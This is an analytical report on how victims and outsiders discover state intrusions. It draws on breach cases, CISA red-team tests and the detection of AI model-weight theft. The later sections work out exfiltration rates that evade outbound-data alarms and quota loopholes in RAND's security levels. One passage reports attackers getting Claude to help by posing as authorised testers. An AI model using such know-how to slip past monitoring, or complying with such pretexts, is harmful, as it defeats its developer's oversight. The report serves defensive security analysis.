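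On November 14, the intruders began trying the credentials. They failed to get into several systems but got into a rented cloud environment that held no sensitive data. The next day they reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs. They read 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, including some on Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. An alarm for bulk reading would probably have missed such a small number.

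On November 16, the intruders created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and added it to several groups, so that they could return if Cloudflare closed the account they had used first. They then stayed away for most of three days. On November 22, they installed Sliver, a program for controlling a machine remotely. Over the next day, they looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and packed 76 of them into archives on the server.

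At 15:58 on November 23, the American Thanksgiving holiday, the intruders added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators. An automated alert reached the security team two minutes later. The team disabled that account at 16:35 and found the fake employee account at 17:23, but didn't remove Sliver until the following day. The intruders' last known activity came almost 19 hours after the alert.

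Cloudflare's detection was therefore very fast if measured from the change that triggered the alert, but rather slow if measured from the break-in, because the intruders didn't make that change until their ninth day. The alert covered only that kind of change, so they might have stayed much longer if they had settled for the access they already had.

Cloudflare knew that the intruders had archived the 76 repositories but couldn't confirm whether the archives had left its network, so it treated them as stolen. Most of the repositories described how the company's network, backups and log-ins worked. Staff searched the code for passwords and keys and changed any they found. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials across the company and examined 4,893 systems. CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired to check its work, found no activity that the company had missed.

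This late discovery still prevented much of the possible harm, because a password in stolen code is useless once its owner changes it. Prince and colleagues also say they don't consider Cloudflare's source code especially valuable, since the company sells a service and has published much of its code. A company has no comparable remedy if the stolen files are valuable in themselves.

### A familiar group in Microsoft's email

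While Cloudflare was removing its intruders, the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds campaign was entering Microsoft, which calls the group Midnight Blizzard. In its first statement on the case, Microsoft (2024) said that the group had gained access in late November 2023 and that its own security team had detected the attack on January 12, 2024.

The group used a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It tried only a small number of accounts and routed its attempts through home internet connections, whose addresses ordinary customers also use. The intruders got into an old test account that had no second log-in check and used it to take over a forgotten test application with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They then used those permissions to let their own applications open employees' mailboxes.

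Microsoft (2024) told other defenders that its investigators found the group by reviewing records of Exchange Web Services, an interface through which programs read email, and combining them with what they already knew of the group's habits. The State Department had caught Storm-0558 in much the same way seven months earlier, by checking which applications were opening the department's mail. Microsoft warned that lists of suspicious internet addresses would not have been enough, because the group changed its addresses often.

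Microsoft says it found the intrusion through a review of logs, although its products include automatic alerts for several of the steps the group took, such as an application suddenly reading a large number of emails. It doesn't explain what prompted the review. Another company had received a warning about the same group a month earlier, so an outside tip can't be ruled out, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests one.

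By the time they were discovered, the intruders had taken emails and attachments from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. They had first looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached its source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had reached some source code repositories and was using information from the stolen emails to try to get in again. An early list of what intruders took can be accurate and still understate the eventual loss.

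### Two warnings to Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and other business computing equipment, received the earlier warning. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of breaches, contains HPE's notice to investors. On December 12, 2023, HPE "was notified" that a group it believed to be Midnight Blizzard had been in its cloud-based email. The intruders had been taking data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May.

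This was the second warning. In June 2023, someone had told HPE that intruders had taken a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. HPE immediately investigated with outside experts and tried to remove the intruders. It now thinks the two incidents are probably related.

If HPE's dates are right, the intruders were already reading its email when the first investigation began. That investigation either missed the mailbox access or failed to end it, and the second warning came 165 to 194 days later. HPE learned from the external notification in June where to start looking, but not how far the intrusion went.

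Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) has not identified who warned it, and didn't respond when The Record, a security news site, asked. Its *Notice of Data Event*, a letter from its lawyers to Maryland's attorney general, repeats only that the company "was notified". Microsoft discovered its own breach a month after the warning, so that discovery can't have prompted it, but Microsoft might have seen the intruders in HPE's mail some other way.

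The case is probably an external notification, but a company might also use that phrase for a call from a monitoring service it pays, and Mandiant's method could count such a call as internal detection.

### Google, RSA and the companies they could warn

Google itself discovered the state intruders who attacked it as part of the campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that in mid-December 2009 the company detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property.

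The security team was at first inclined to blame a disoriented intern for the odd activity on its screens, according to an extract on Literary Hub from a book about the breach. Heather Adkins, who ran the team, recalled that "we weren't trained to think about spies". As at FireEye in 2020, the evidence could be explained innocently, and the intrusion was discovered because someone did not accept that explanation.

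Google did not publish a date for the first access. Middleton's *Operation Aurora* dates the wider series of attacks from mid-2009. If the intruders entered Google then, they went unseen for about six months. But the campaign had many targets, and they may have reached Google late in it, so this report leaves the interval blank.

While investigating, Google found that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in finance, media, chemicals and other industries, and began notifying them. One internal detection can therefore lead to twenty or more external notifications. If this table had a row for every company Google warned, outside discovery would look far more common.

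RSA made SecurID, a small device that generated log-in codes for employees at thousands of other organisations. In an open letter in March 2011, its chairman, Art Coviello, said RSA's security systems had identified an attack in progress and that the attackers had extracted some information about SecurID. The letter gave no date for the first access, so the attackers may have had access for days or months before RSA noticed. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The head of the US National Security Agency later attributed the attack on RSA to China.

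### Who noticed the intruders at F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect network traffic for many large companies and government agencies. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, states that the company "learned" on August 9, 2025 that state intruders had got into its systems. The intruders had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix.

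"Learned" would be accurate whether an F5 analyst spotted the intruders or the FBI told the company about them. Some of the coverage lost this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reported that the breach "was detected" that day, which readers could easily take to mean that F5 had detected it. Board Cybersecurity's entry on HPE likewise lists December 12 as the "detected date", although HPE's own notice makes clear that somebody told the company about the breach.

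Other companies have been more direct than F5. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all wrote that they had detected their intruders, and HPE admitted that it had been told. A company that catches a spy by itself has good reason to mention it, so F5's choice of word is a slight hint that an outsider noticed first. But a careful lawyer might choose the same word in either case, and the public record does not establish who noticed.

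The length of the stay is less uncertain, though the reports of it rely on unnamed sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that F5's representatives had told customers the intruders were inside for at least 12 months. A few days later, Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) cited people briefed by F5 who dated the break-in to late 2023, which makes the stay 19 to 22 months. The reports are compatible because the first gives only a minimum.

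According to these people, the intruders got in through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet against the advice it gives its customers. They used BRICKSTORM, the backdoor found at other American technology firms, and moved into F5's VMware systems, where they did almost nothing for more than a year.

One of the people said intruders typically go quiet like this to outlast a victim's logs, which many companies delete after about a year. F5's retention period is not public, but if F5 had kept exactly one year of logs, its records on August 9, 2025 would have begun in August 2024, at least seven months after the break-in. If the late 2023 date is correct, some older evidence must have survived.

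An idle intruder also gives defenders very little to notice. Cloudflare's alert went off because the intruders changed an account, and Microsoft's investigators had mail traffic to examine. During a year of silence at F5, even good tools may have had almost no comparable activity to detect. Threat hunting could still have found the installed backdoor.

### An airline's breach exposes a chipmaker's

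The intrusion at NXP, a Dutch company that designs and makes computer chips, was discovered in the most roundabout way of all the cases here. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, which summarizes an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, reports that a Chinese group called Chimera had access to the company's network from late 2017 to early 2020.

Computable, a trade magazine that also draws on *NRC*, reports that the intruders broke into employees' accounts and then looked for protected servers that held chip designs and trade secrets. NXP's second log-in check didn't keep them out. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed for about two years.

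The intrusion at NXP was discovered after the Dutch airline Transavia noticed, in autumn 2019, that someone had broken into its reservation systems. The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated and found connections between those systems and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. Fox-IT was soon helping NXP remove the same intruders.

NXP learned of the theft because the group used NXP's network in an operation against Transavia, an unrelated airline. Transavia noticed the intrusion and hired investigators, who followed the connections to NXP. If the group had kept the two operations separate, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, the investigation would probably not have led to NXP.

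Accounts differ on what the group took. Van Gerven reports that a large amount of sensitive data left the network, but that it is unclear which designs or software it included. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a database of state cyber operations, lists stolen chip designs and intercepted employee communications. NXP itself may not have a complete list of what the group took during its two years of access.

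According to van Gerven, NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports but didn't disclose the details. In its report for 2020, NXP told investors that in January 2020 it "became aware of a compromise of certain of our systems", and that this had caused no material damage. The report didn't name an intruder or mention Fox-IT. Fox-IT's account of Chimera, published in January 2021, referred to an unnamed European semiconductor company. The fuller story appeared in November 2023, almost four years after the discovery.

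The group may have stayed longer in other networks than in NXP's. Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, had seen the group remain undetected for up to three years, according to Security Magazine. They warned that it might still be active in other victims' networks.

### When the attackers' own supplier notices

In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported that it had detected intrusions into other organisations through the attackers' use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company noticed suspicious use of its service in mid-September, spent about ten days investigating, closed the accounts and notified affected organisations.

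The group had about thirty targets, including large technology companies, and broke into a few of them. Its operators used Claude for most of the work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting through stolen data. They got the model to help partly by posing as security staff running authorised tests.

Anthropic could see the attack being prepared and carried out, without access to any victim's network, because the instructions passed through its own systems. The organisations it warned received an external notification from a kind of outsider that did not exist in the earlier cases. Anthropic did not name the targets, so it's hard to check whether any of them had noticed the intrusion before the warning.

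A supplier cannot see what attackers do with a model they run on their own machines. Anthropic could catch the group only while the group depended on its service, and the same was true of Microsoft and the intruders who used its stolen key.

### How a case gets into the table

The table leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, as any incident-response dataset does, and those that victims found and kept to themselves. NXP would probably have been missing too if *NRC* had not pursued the story, because the company's 2020 annual report does not give the date of the break-in or identify who noticed it.

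Disclosure can also depend on the law. HPE decided that the June 2023 intrusion had not materially affected the company, and investors apparently learned of it only when HPE reported the second intrusion. The US Justice Department approved a delay for F5, which published its notice 67 days after learning of its breach. Other intrusions may still be undisclosed for similar reasons.

Whether a firm chooses to disclose an intrusion may depend on who noticed it. Suppose that victims find 40 of 100 state intrusions themselves and outsiders find the other 60. If a quarter of the intrusions found by victims and a tenth of those found by outsiders become public, the public record will contain 10 of the former and 6 of the latter, and victims will seem to have found 63% of the intrusions instead of 40%. If the two publication rates were swapped, victims would seem to have found only 21%.

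Victims detected the intrusion themselves in four of the eleven cases, but that share is no guide to how often victims notice first, because the cases that become public may be biased in either direction. Cloudflare published a long, detailed account of an intrusion it had caught, while NXP disclosed very little about one it had missed for two years. That pattern would make companies look more vigilant than they are. But when outsiders discover an intrusion, more people can talk about it, and Fox-IT described NXP's intruders before NXP did.

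The intervals have a similar weakness. The two self-detections with known start dates took nine days and about seven weeks. Most of the outside discoveries took much longer, partly because, as in Mandiant's figures, outsiders can find only the intruders that the victim has missed. Google and RSA did not publish start dates, which might have changed the comparison.

Publication also affects the last column, because the cases in which victims noticed in time are the least likely to become public. A company that stops a state intruder before he takes anything has little to report to customers or investors, and may never learn that he worked for a government. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, described the attack it had blocked on its Orion server only after FireEye had exposed the whole campaign. The table therefore doesn't show that victims always notice too late, even though in every row data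 had left or the victim assumed it had.

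## Tests in which defenders were not told of the attack

Red-team exercises can include companies that never notice the intruder, which tables of discovered intrusions necessarily leave out. The red team also knows when the intrusion began, even if the company has deleted its old logs.

CISA, the US agency that investigated one of the BRICKSTORM cases, runs such tests and occasionally publishes the results. Between February 2023 and August 2026 it described tests at five unnamed organisations. A few insiders, whom CISA calls trusted agents, usually knew about the test, but the security staff didn't.

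| Organisation | Test | What the security staff noticed of the quiet intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Large critical-infrastructure organisation | Three months in 2022 | Nothing |
| Federal agency | Eight months in 2023, the first five without notice | Apparently nothing in five months |
| Critical-infrastructure organisation | About three months, published November 2024 | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA reported the flaw it had used |
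| Government-sector organisation | Published August 2026 | Nothing |
| Water utility | Published August 2026 | The first infected workstations, within 20 minutes |

If nobody notices the testers before they stop, the test gives only a minimum dwell time. Suppose five companies each face a 90-day test, and two of them find the testers, on days 10 and 40. The median dwell time for all five is more than 90 days, while the median for the two discovered intrusions is 25 days.

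### Ten noisy actions without a reaction

The first organisation asked for its test, and CISA (2023) reports that its testers spent the first phase trying to stay hidden. They took over the organisation's Windows domain, which controls accounts and log-ins across a Windows network, and moved between sites in different parts of the country. Security staff who find something suspicious during a test can ask, through the trusted agents, whether it belongs to the testers, but nobody at this organisation did.

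In the second phase, the testers carried out 13 actions that they wanted the defenders to see, but ten drew no reported reaction. The testers sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside machine, created new administrator accounts and locked existing administrators out of theirs.

The other three each drew a reaction. The organisation cut short a bulk collection of account information and isolated the machine involved, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA states in its summary that the organisation did not detect the testers even when they tried to provoke a response, but its own list of reactions contradicts this.

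The organisation had some effective defences. The testers found no easily exploitable service on more than three million internet addresses, and they couldn't crack the password of any of 610 service accounts. They were trying to reach two especially sensitive systems. A second log-in check kept them out of one, and they ran out of time before they could try a promising route to the other. The defences protected those systems for three months while nobody noticed the testers, but a spy with no deadline could have kept trying.

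### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA designed its SILENTSHIELD exercises partly to measure how long a state intruder could remain in a network. The exercise it published in July 2024 targeted a large civilian agency of the US government. CISA can test such agencies without their permission, so the result may be less affected by which organisations volunteer.

After five months, CISA told the agency's security team about the intrusion. The team did not appear to be investigating it, even though the testers had by then begun using cruder tools to attract attention. The dwell time was therefore at least about 150 days, longer than the 122-day median for Mandiant's espionage cases, but one test is not enough to tell whether that median is too low.

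The agency's EDR software detected and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the file that gave them access to their first Windows machine, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators also spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on another part of the network, but the testers could see them doing it and reinstalled their software elsewhere.

The security team did not know about the administrators' investigation. The agency's forensic analysts wrote a report on the first break-in, but they concentrated on the vulnerable servers and left out what the administrators had found. Nobody put the clues together, even though they were all inside one agency rather than scattered among unrelated organisations, as in the SolarWinds case.

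The agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. By the time CISA told the security team about the intrusion, those logs no longer covered its first two or three months. Analysts also trusted file dates that the testers had changed, so they misjudged when events happened. The testers hadn't deleted any system logs, though a real spy might have.

### A warning that started a hunt

In the third test, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the testers got into a critical-infrastructure organisation through a hidden access page on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security assessment. CISA considered the weakness so serious that it officially reported it to the organisation during the test, which gave the defenders a tip.

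The defenders took the site off the public internet and began looking for intruders. A week later they established that someone had used the access page to reach the internal network, and declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the testers from all but four of the machines they had entered, partly by studying network traffic records. They also noticed someone using a powerful administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods, much as the State Department had noticed unusual access to its email.

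The defenders did far worse on the Windows side of the network, missing most of the activity. EDR caught only a few of the testers' programs. It helped block their first phishing attempt, but nobody read the alert. In an older part of the network without EDR, the testers were never detected.

CISA had also told the federal agency's trusted agents about the flaw its testers used there. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not thoroughly check the affected servers for signs that someone had already exploited the flaw. A thorough check would have found traces of the testers.

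The test can't show whether the organisation would eventually have removed the intruders completely, because the testers and trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the intruders and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. In a real attack, the defenders would also have had to shut down an important server, interrupting hundreds of systems.

### The same attack on two organisations

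CISA's latest exercise is the closest to a controlled experiment. Its testers attacked a government-sector organisation and a water utility at the same time. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, a security body for the water industry, describes the methods used on the two as nearly identical.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* that the security staff examined the resulting alerts and isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the testers took over four workstations, then the domain and several sensitive business systems, without any effective response.

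In most tests, a missing reaction could mean that the staff saw something and failed to report it. At the government organisation, the testers could check this by reading the security team's email, and they saw that alerts arrived but nobody acted on them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the testers also watched the security team's computers.

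The software had rated these alerts as low or medium severity, and they appeared among thousands of false alarms, some rated higher. Staff did look at one genuine alert, from a server used to manage other computers, but dismissed it as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). They had no procedure for passing on a doubtful case and little authority to act alone.

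The utility's success was also limited. After its staff cut the testers off, the trusted agents gave them access to another ordinary machine so the exercise could continue. From there, the testers took over the utility's domain and gained access to every employee's mailbox. The defenders noticed them again at several points, blocking a cloud account they were using and isolating a machine that led towards the industrial equipment. The defenders also spotted an unusual volume of requests to Microsoft's cloud services, but Paganini notes that this was only after the testers had got into the cloud.

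A real intruder would not have received a replacement machine. He would have had to find another way in, and the staff might have caught him again. But the second half of the test suggests that the utility relied heavily on catching intruders in the first 20 minutes. An intruder who went unnoticed for longer could probably have read a great deal of email before anyone stopped him.

In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a company that sells security software, says the utility could pick out unusual activity because it knew what normal activity looked like. That fits the evidence, but she goes too far in saying that the gap between the utility and the government organisation "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA called the utility's response mature and partly blamed the government organisation's several security centres, which used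 different EDR products and couldn't see each other's alerts.

### Alerts that nobody followed up

At three of the five organisations, security software raised an alert about the testers, but staff did not follow it up. Another detection tool would not have solved that problem and might have produced more unhelpful alerts.

A large number of false alarms can cause even a diligent team to miss an intruder. Suppose a company gets 5,000 alerts a month, five of them genuine, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 830 hours, which is more than five full-time analysts can work in a month. If the company has only two, most alerts will go unchecked. The analysts will start with the alerts that the software rates as most severe, so they may never get to an intruder whose activity looks only mildly suspicious.

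Analysts spend 68% of their day sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, according to a figure IT Pro cites from ExtraHop, which sells network-monitoring products. ExtraHop benefits from making this work look burdensome, but CISA's account of the government organisation describes the same problem.

An alert about a second phone led FireEye to the SolarWinds intruders. The tests suggest that many organisations would have ignored that alert or explained it away.

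### Whether anyone noticed data leaving

The results on outgoing data are the most relevant to theft. In the 2022 test, most of the organisation's servers could send data to the internet without restriction, and the 1 GB transfer drew no reported reaction.

At the federal agency, a fault in one of the testers' programs produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as abnormal. Over five hours, that is about 3.6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one video stream. The traffic came from the testers' control software rather than from copied files, so it accidentally tested whether the agency watched its connections but did not simulate a theft.

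The organisation in the November 2024 test did better. It probably blocked the testers' first attempt to send out 1 GB, because the data had to pass through a proxy, a server that relays traffic to the internet. The testers then succeeded by sending the data in smaller pieces. Hours later, the defenders blocked the outside address the testers were using and removed them from the machine, which was quick compared with the cases in the previous section.

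CISA recommends limiting how much data can pass through a proxy and manually checking the proxy's records. The limits can stop or slow a transfer, and the checks may catch one that stays below the limits. None of these transfers was larger than a few gigabytes, so they don't show how defenders would react to one a hundred times the size.

### From five organisations to an AI developer

Of the five organisations, only the water utility noticed the first stage of the intrusion without help. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from less than 1% to about 72%.

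The five organisations are not a random sample. Four volunteered, and an organisation may ask for a test because it takes security seriously or because it knows it has problems. CISA also publishes few of its exercises, and may prefer those with a clear lesson. However, CISA says its testers gain access to Active Directory, the Microsoft system behind a Windows domain, in most of their engagements, and rarely find defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. This suggests that the published failures are not unusual among the organisations CISA tests.

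Under the rules of the tests, CISA's testers reported flaws they had exploited and performed some actions to be seen, which made them easier to find than a careful spy. But they also stopped after a few months, which gave defenders less time to find them. A spy who stays for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM campaign, gives defenders more chances to notice him, although he can spend much of that time doing nothing.

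CISA doesn't describe any of the five organizations as a technology firm or AI developer. A large AI developer may have more skilled security staff than a water utility, but its researchers also routinely move large files between machines, so an unusual transfer may be harder to spot. These exercises therefore can't show whether its defenders would notice someone copying its model weights.

To test whether a developer would notice the theft of a model's weights, testers could place a decoy file of the same size and format alongside the real weights, to avoid risking a real model. They would then try to copy the decoy and send it out without warning the security staff. The developer would need to publish whether anyone noticed each step and how long it took them to notice. Some of the testers would also need to start with an employee's access. If they all started from outside and never reached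 the file, the result would show that the developer's barriers had worked, as they did in 2022, but not whether anyone would have noticed the theft.

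## What a theft of model weights would leave for the victim to see

An AI developer can notice a theft of its model weights when the thief enters its network, reads the stored file, moves the data out, or uses the copy. The file itself will not show the theft, because copying it leaves the original unaltered, as SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* points out.

| Stage | What the developer might notice | Why it might notice nothing |
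|---|---|---|
| Entry | A strange log-in or an EDR alert | The thief is an employee, or has an employee's password |
| Access to the stored weights | An account or program that doesn't normally read the file | Many systems read it every day, or the thief finds a copy that nobody tracks |
| Transfer out | More data leaving than usual | The transfer is small beside normal traffic, or someone carries a drive out of the building |
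| Later use | A public leak, or a tip from a government | The thief runs the model on his own machines |

### Getting in and reaching the file

Someone who steals weights may not need to break into the company's network. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study on protecting weights and listed 38 methods a thief might use. These methods include bribing an employee, placing a trained agent in a job at the company, and walking into a data centre.

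An employee with permission to read the weights raises no alarm by logging in, but colleagues may notice behaviour that software doesn't detect. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure excludes employees who weren't caught, and they presumably worried their colleagues less.

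However the thief got in, he has to read the weights to copy them, so a complete log of access to the file would include the theft. The theft would be hard to pick out, because programs also read the file for ordinary reasons in all five settings where RAND says developers need to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use, the service to customers, and copies that run at another organisation's site. For instance, a server has to load the weights before it can answer customers.

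As the State Department did with its mailboxes, a developer would need to learn which accounts and programs usually read the weights, and what they usually do next.

RAND thinks developers can shorten that list, because most uses don't require free access to the whole file. A server can accept a customer's text and return the model's answer without letting anyone read the weights. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs the full weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was in the low tens, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical.

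A log of access to the central store of weights would also miss the theft of a copy kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

A developer can also plant a decoy, a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open, so an alert from it would rarely be a false alarm. RAND recommends decoys but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. An intruder who already knows where the real file is can ignore them.

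### Running the copy elsewhere

Unlike the intruders who stole Microsoft's signing key, a thief with a copy of a model's weights never has to contact the owner's systems to use it. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The developer also can't cancel the copy the way Microsoft cancelled the key.

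The transfer is probably the last event that the developer's own systems can record. The developer might still hear of the theft later if the thief published the file or sold access to the model, or if a friendly intelligence agency learned that someone was using it. These would all be external notifications, and a state that ran the model quietly for its own purposes would avoid most of them.

### How fast a terabyte has to leave

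The size of the file depends on how many parameters (learned numbers) the model has and how much space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). RAND reported in 2024 that the largest models already needed terabytes of storage.

The table shows how fast the data would leave if a thief spread the transfer evenly over each of three periods: Mandiant's median dwell time for all intrusions in 2025, its median for espionage, and the average stay in the BRICKSTORM campaign.

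| Length of the transfer | Rate for 1 TB | Amount per day | Rate at half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 830 kB per second | 71 GB | 410 kB per second |
| 122 days | 95 kB per second | 8.2 GB | 47 kB per second |
| 393 days | 29 kB per second | 2.5 GB | 15 kB per second |

None of these rates would stand out on a busy network. A thief who stole 1 TB over 122 days would send about 8 GB a day, the amount that a federal agency's tools let through in one afternoon of CISA's test.

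Real intruders also need time to find the file, which leaves less time to send it. If an intruder took 60 of his 122 days to reach the weights, he would have to send about 190 kB per second for the other 62.

The thief might also copy the weights quickly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 1 TB takes a little over two hours. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a very fast theft can end before people can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model.

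Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic helps even if nobody is watching at the time, because it can lengthen a theft from two hours to several weeks.

### Why the limit has to count the total

An alarm based on transfer speed does little against a patient thief. One set at 1 MB per second would miss all three transfers in the table. The company could catch them only by adding up its outbound data over a longer period.

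Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever the machines holding its weights send out 100 GB more than normal within a set period. The table shows when the alarm would go off for each transfer of 1 TB.

| Counting period | 14-day transfer | 122-day transfer | 393-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 30 days | Day 2 | Day 13 | No alarm |
| 90 days | Day 2 | Day 13 | Day 40 |

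When the alarm does go off, the thief has between 10% and 14% of the file. If the company keeps traffic records for 90 days and discovers a 393-day transfer only when it finishes, the records will cover about 230 GB of the stolen terabyte.

RAND's advice suggests that even a 100 GB allowance is too large. Models can perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the 1 TB file. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a fraction of them. RAND therefore tells developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. For a 1 TB model that is 100 GB, so the alarm in the example would go off just as the thief finished.

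The example also assumes that the company can predict its normal traffic very closely. This is probably true for a store of finished models, which has little reason to send anything to the internet, but less so for servers that answer customers. Data centres that run models often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day, according to Rinberg and colleagues. If a company sends out 500 GB a day, an extra 100 GB over 90 days is about 0.2% of the usual 45,000 GB. Customer demand surely varies by more than that.

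### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class describes a security level (SL) that would probably stop it. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A record of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit, and either a block on unauthorised copies or regular searches for them |
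| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic alerts for unusual traffic, manual spot checks, and decoys |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Limits on all output built into the hardware, an alert for anything outside known patterns, and regular attempts to get data out |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, with several people reviewing whatever leaves it |

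SL4 and SL5 are the most relevant levels for a developer worried about state intruders. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the levels for weights and adds a parallel set for research know-how.

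RAND suggests limiting the total amount of data that leaves the protected machines, as well as the speed. At SL4, it suggests a yearly total of no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model that is 50 GB, so copying the whole file over those connections would take about 20 years.

A developer that sets a quota for each researcher without adding the quotas up can allow far more output than it intended, as one of RAND's own examples shows. At SL3, researchers may run their own programs on the weights if the system's combined output stays below, for instance, 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND then suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and allowing perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, 60 times the limit, though an intruder would have to control all 50 to take that much.

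Under SL4, the developer also defines a small set of normal activities on the protected machines and investigates everything else, rather than looking for activity that resembles an attack, as is usual. This could work well for a machine with only a few jobs, but RAND accepts that it may not be feasible for all of a company's systems. Across a whole network, it could produce more false alarms than the security staff can handle.

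### What developers say they do

In 2024, RAND observed that AI companies' safety policies, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had not yet defined concrete plans for security. In May 2025, when Anthropic adopted a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company said it expected to tighten the limits over time.

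Anthropic's report on these protections also lists controls on the software that staff computers can run, and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. The two-person requirement could help to reveal a theft as well as prevent one, because a thief using one employee's account would need approval from another employee, who might question the request.

The same report presents the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy at the time also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The limits may well hinder a state intruder, but the company did not claim that they would stop a determined one.

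Later documents give outsiders a little more information. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models among its aims, and the first Risk Report published under the third version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a section on notable security controls. Since April 2026, the policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an external review of such reports. A reviewer could usefully check whether the company adds up outgoing data over months, since this matters more against a patient state intruder than limiting the data's speed does.

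Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people working to make SL5 possible. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. If that was right, most of them had not yet reached the level that RAND considers necessary against ordinary state operations. They may have improved since.

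### Whether the size of the file is enough of an advantage

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A strict yearly limit seems practical for a store of finished weights or a research system, but on the servers that answer a company's customers it would cut those customers off.

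Rinberg and colleagues, who looked at those servers, list two advantages for the defender. The weights are large, and a model's work is predictable because it consists of mathematical operations and text. The attacker's main advantage is the huge number of requests that customers expect to make every day. A larger model therefore makes theft easier to spot only if traffic grows more slowly than the model.

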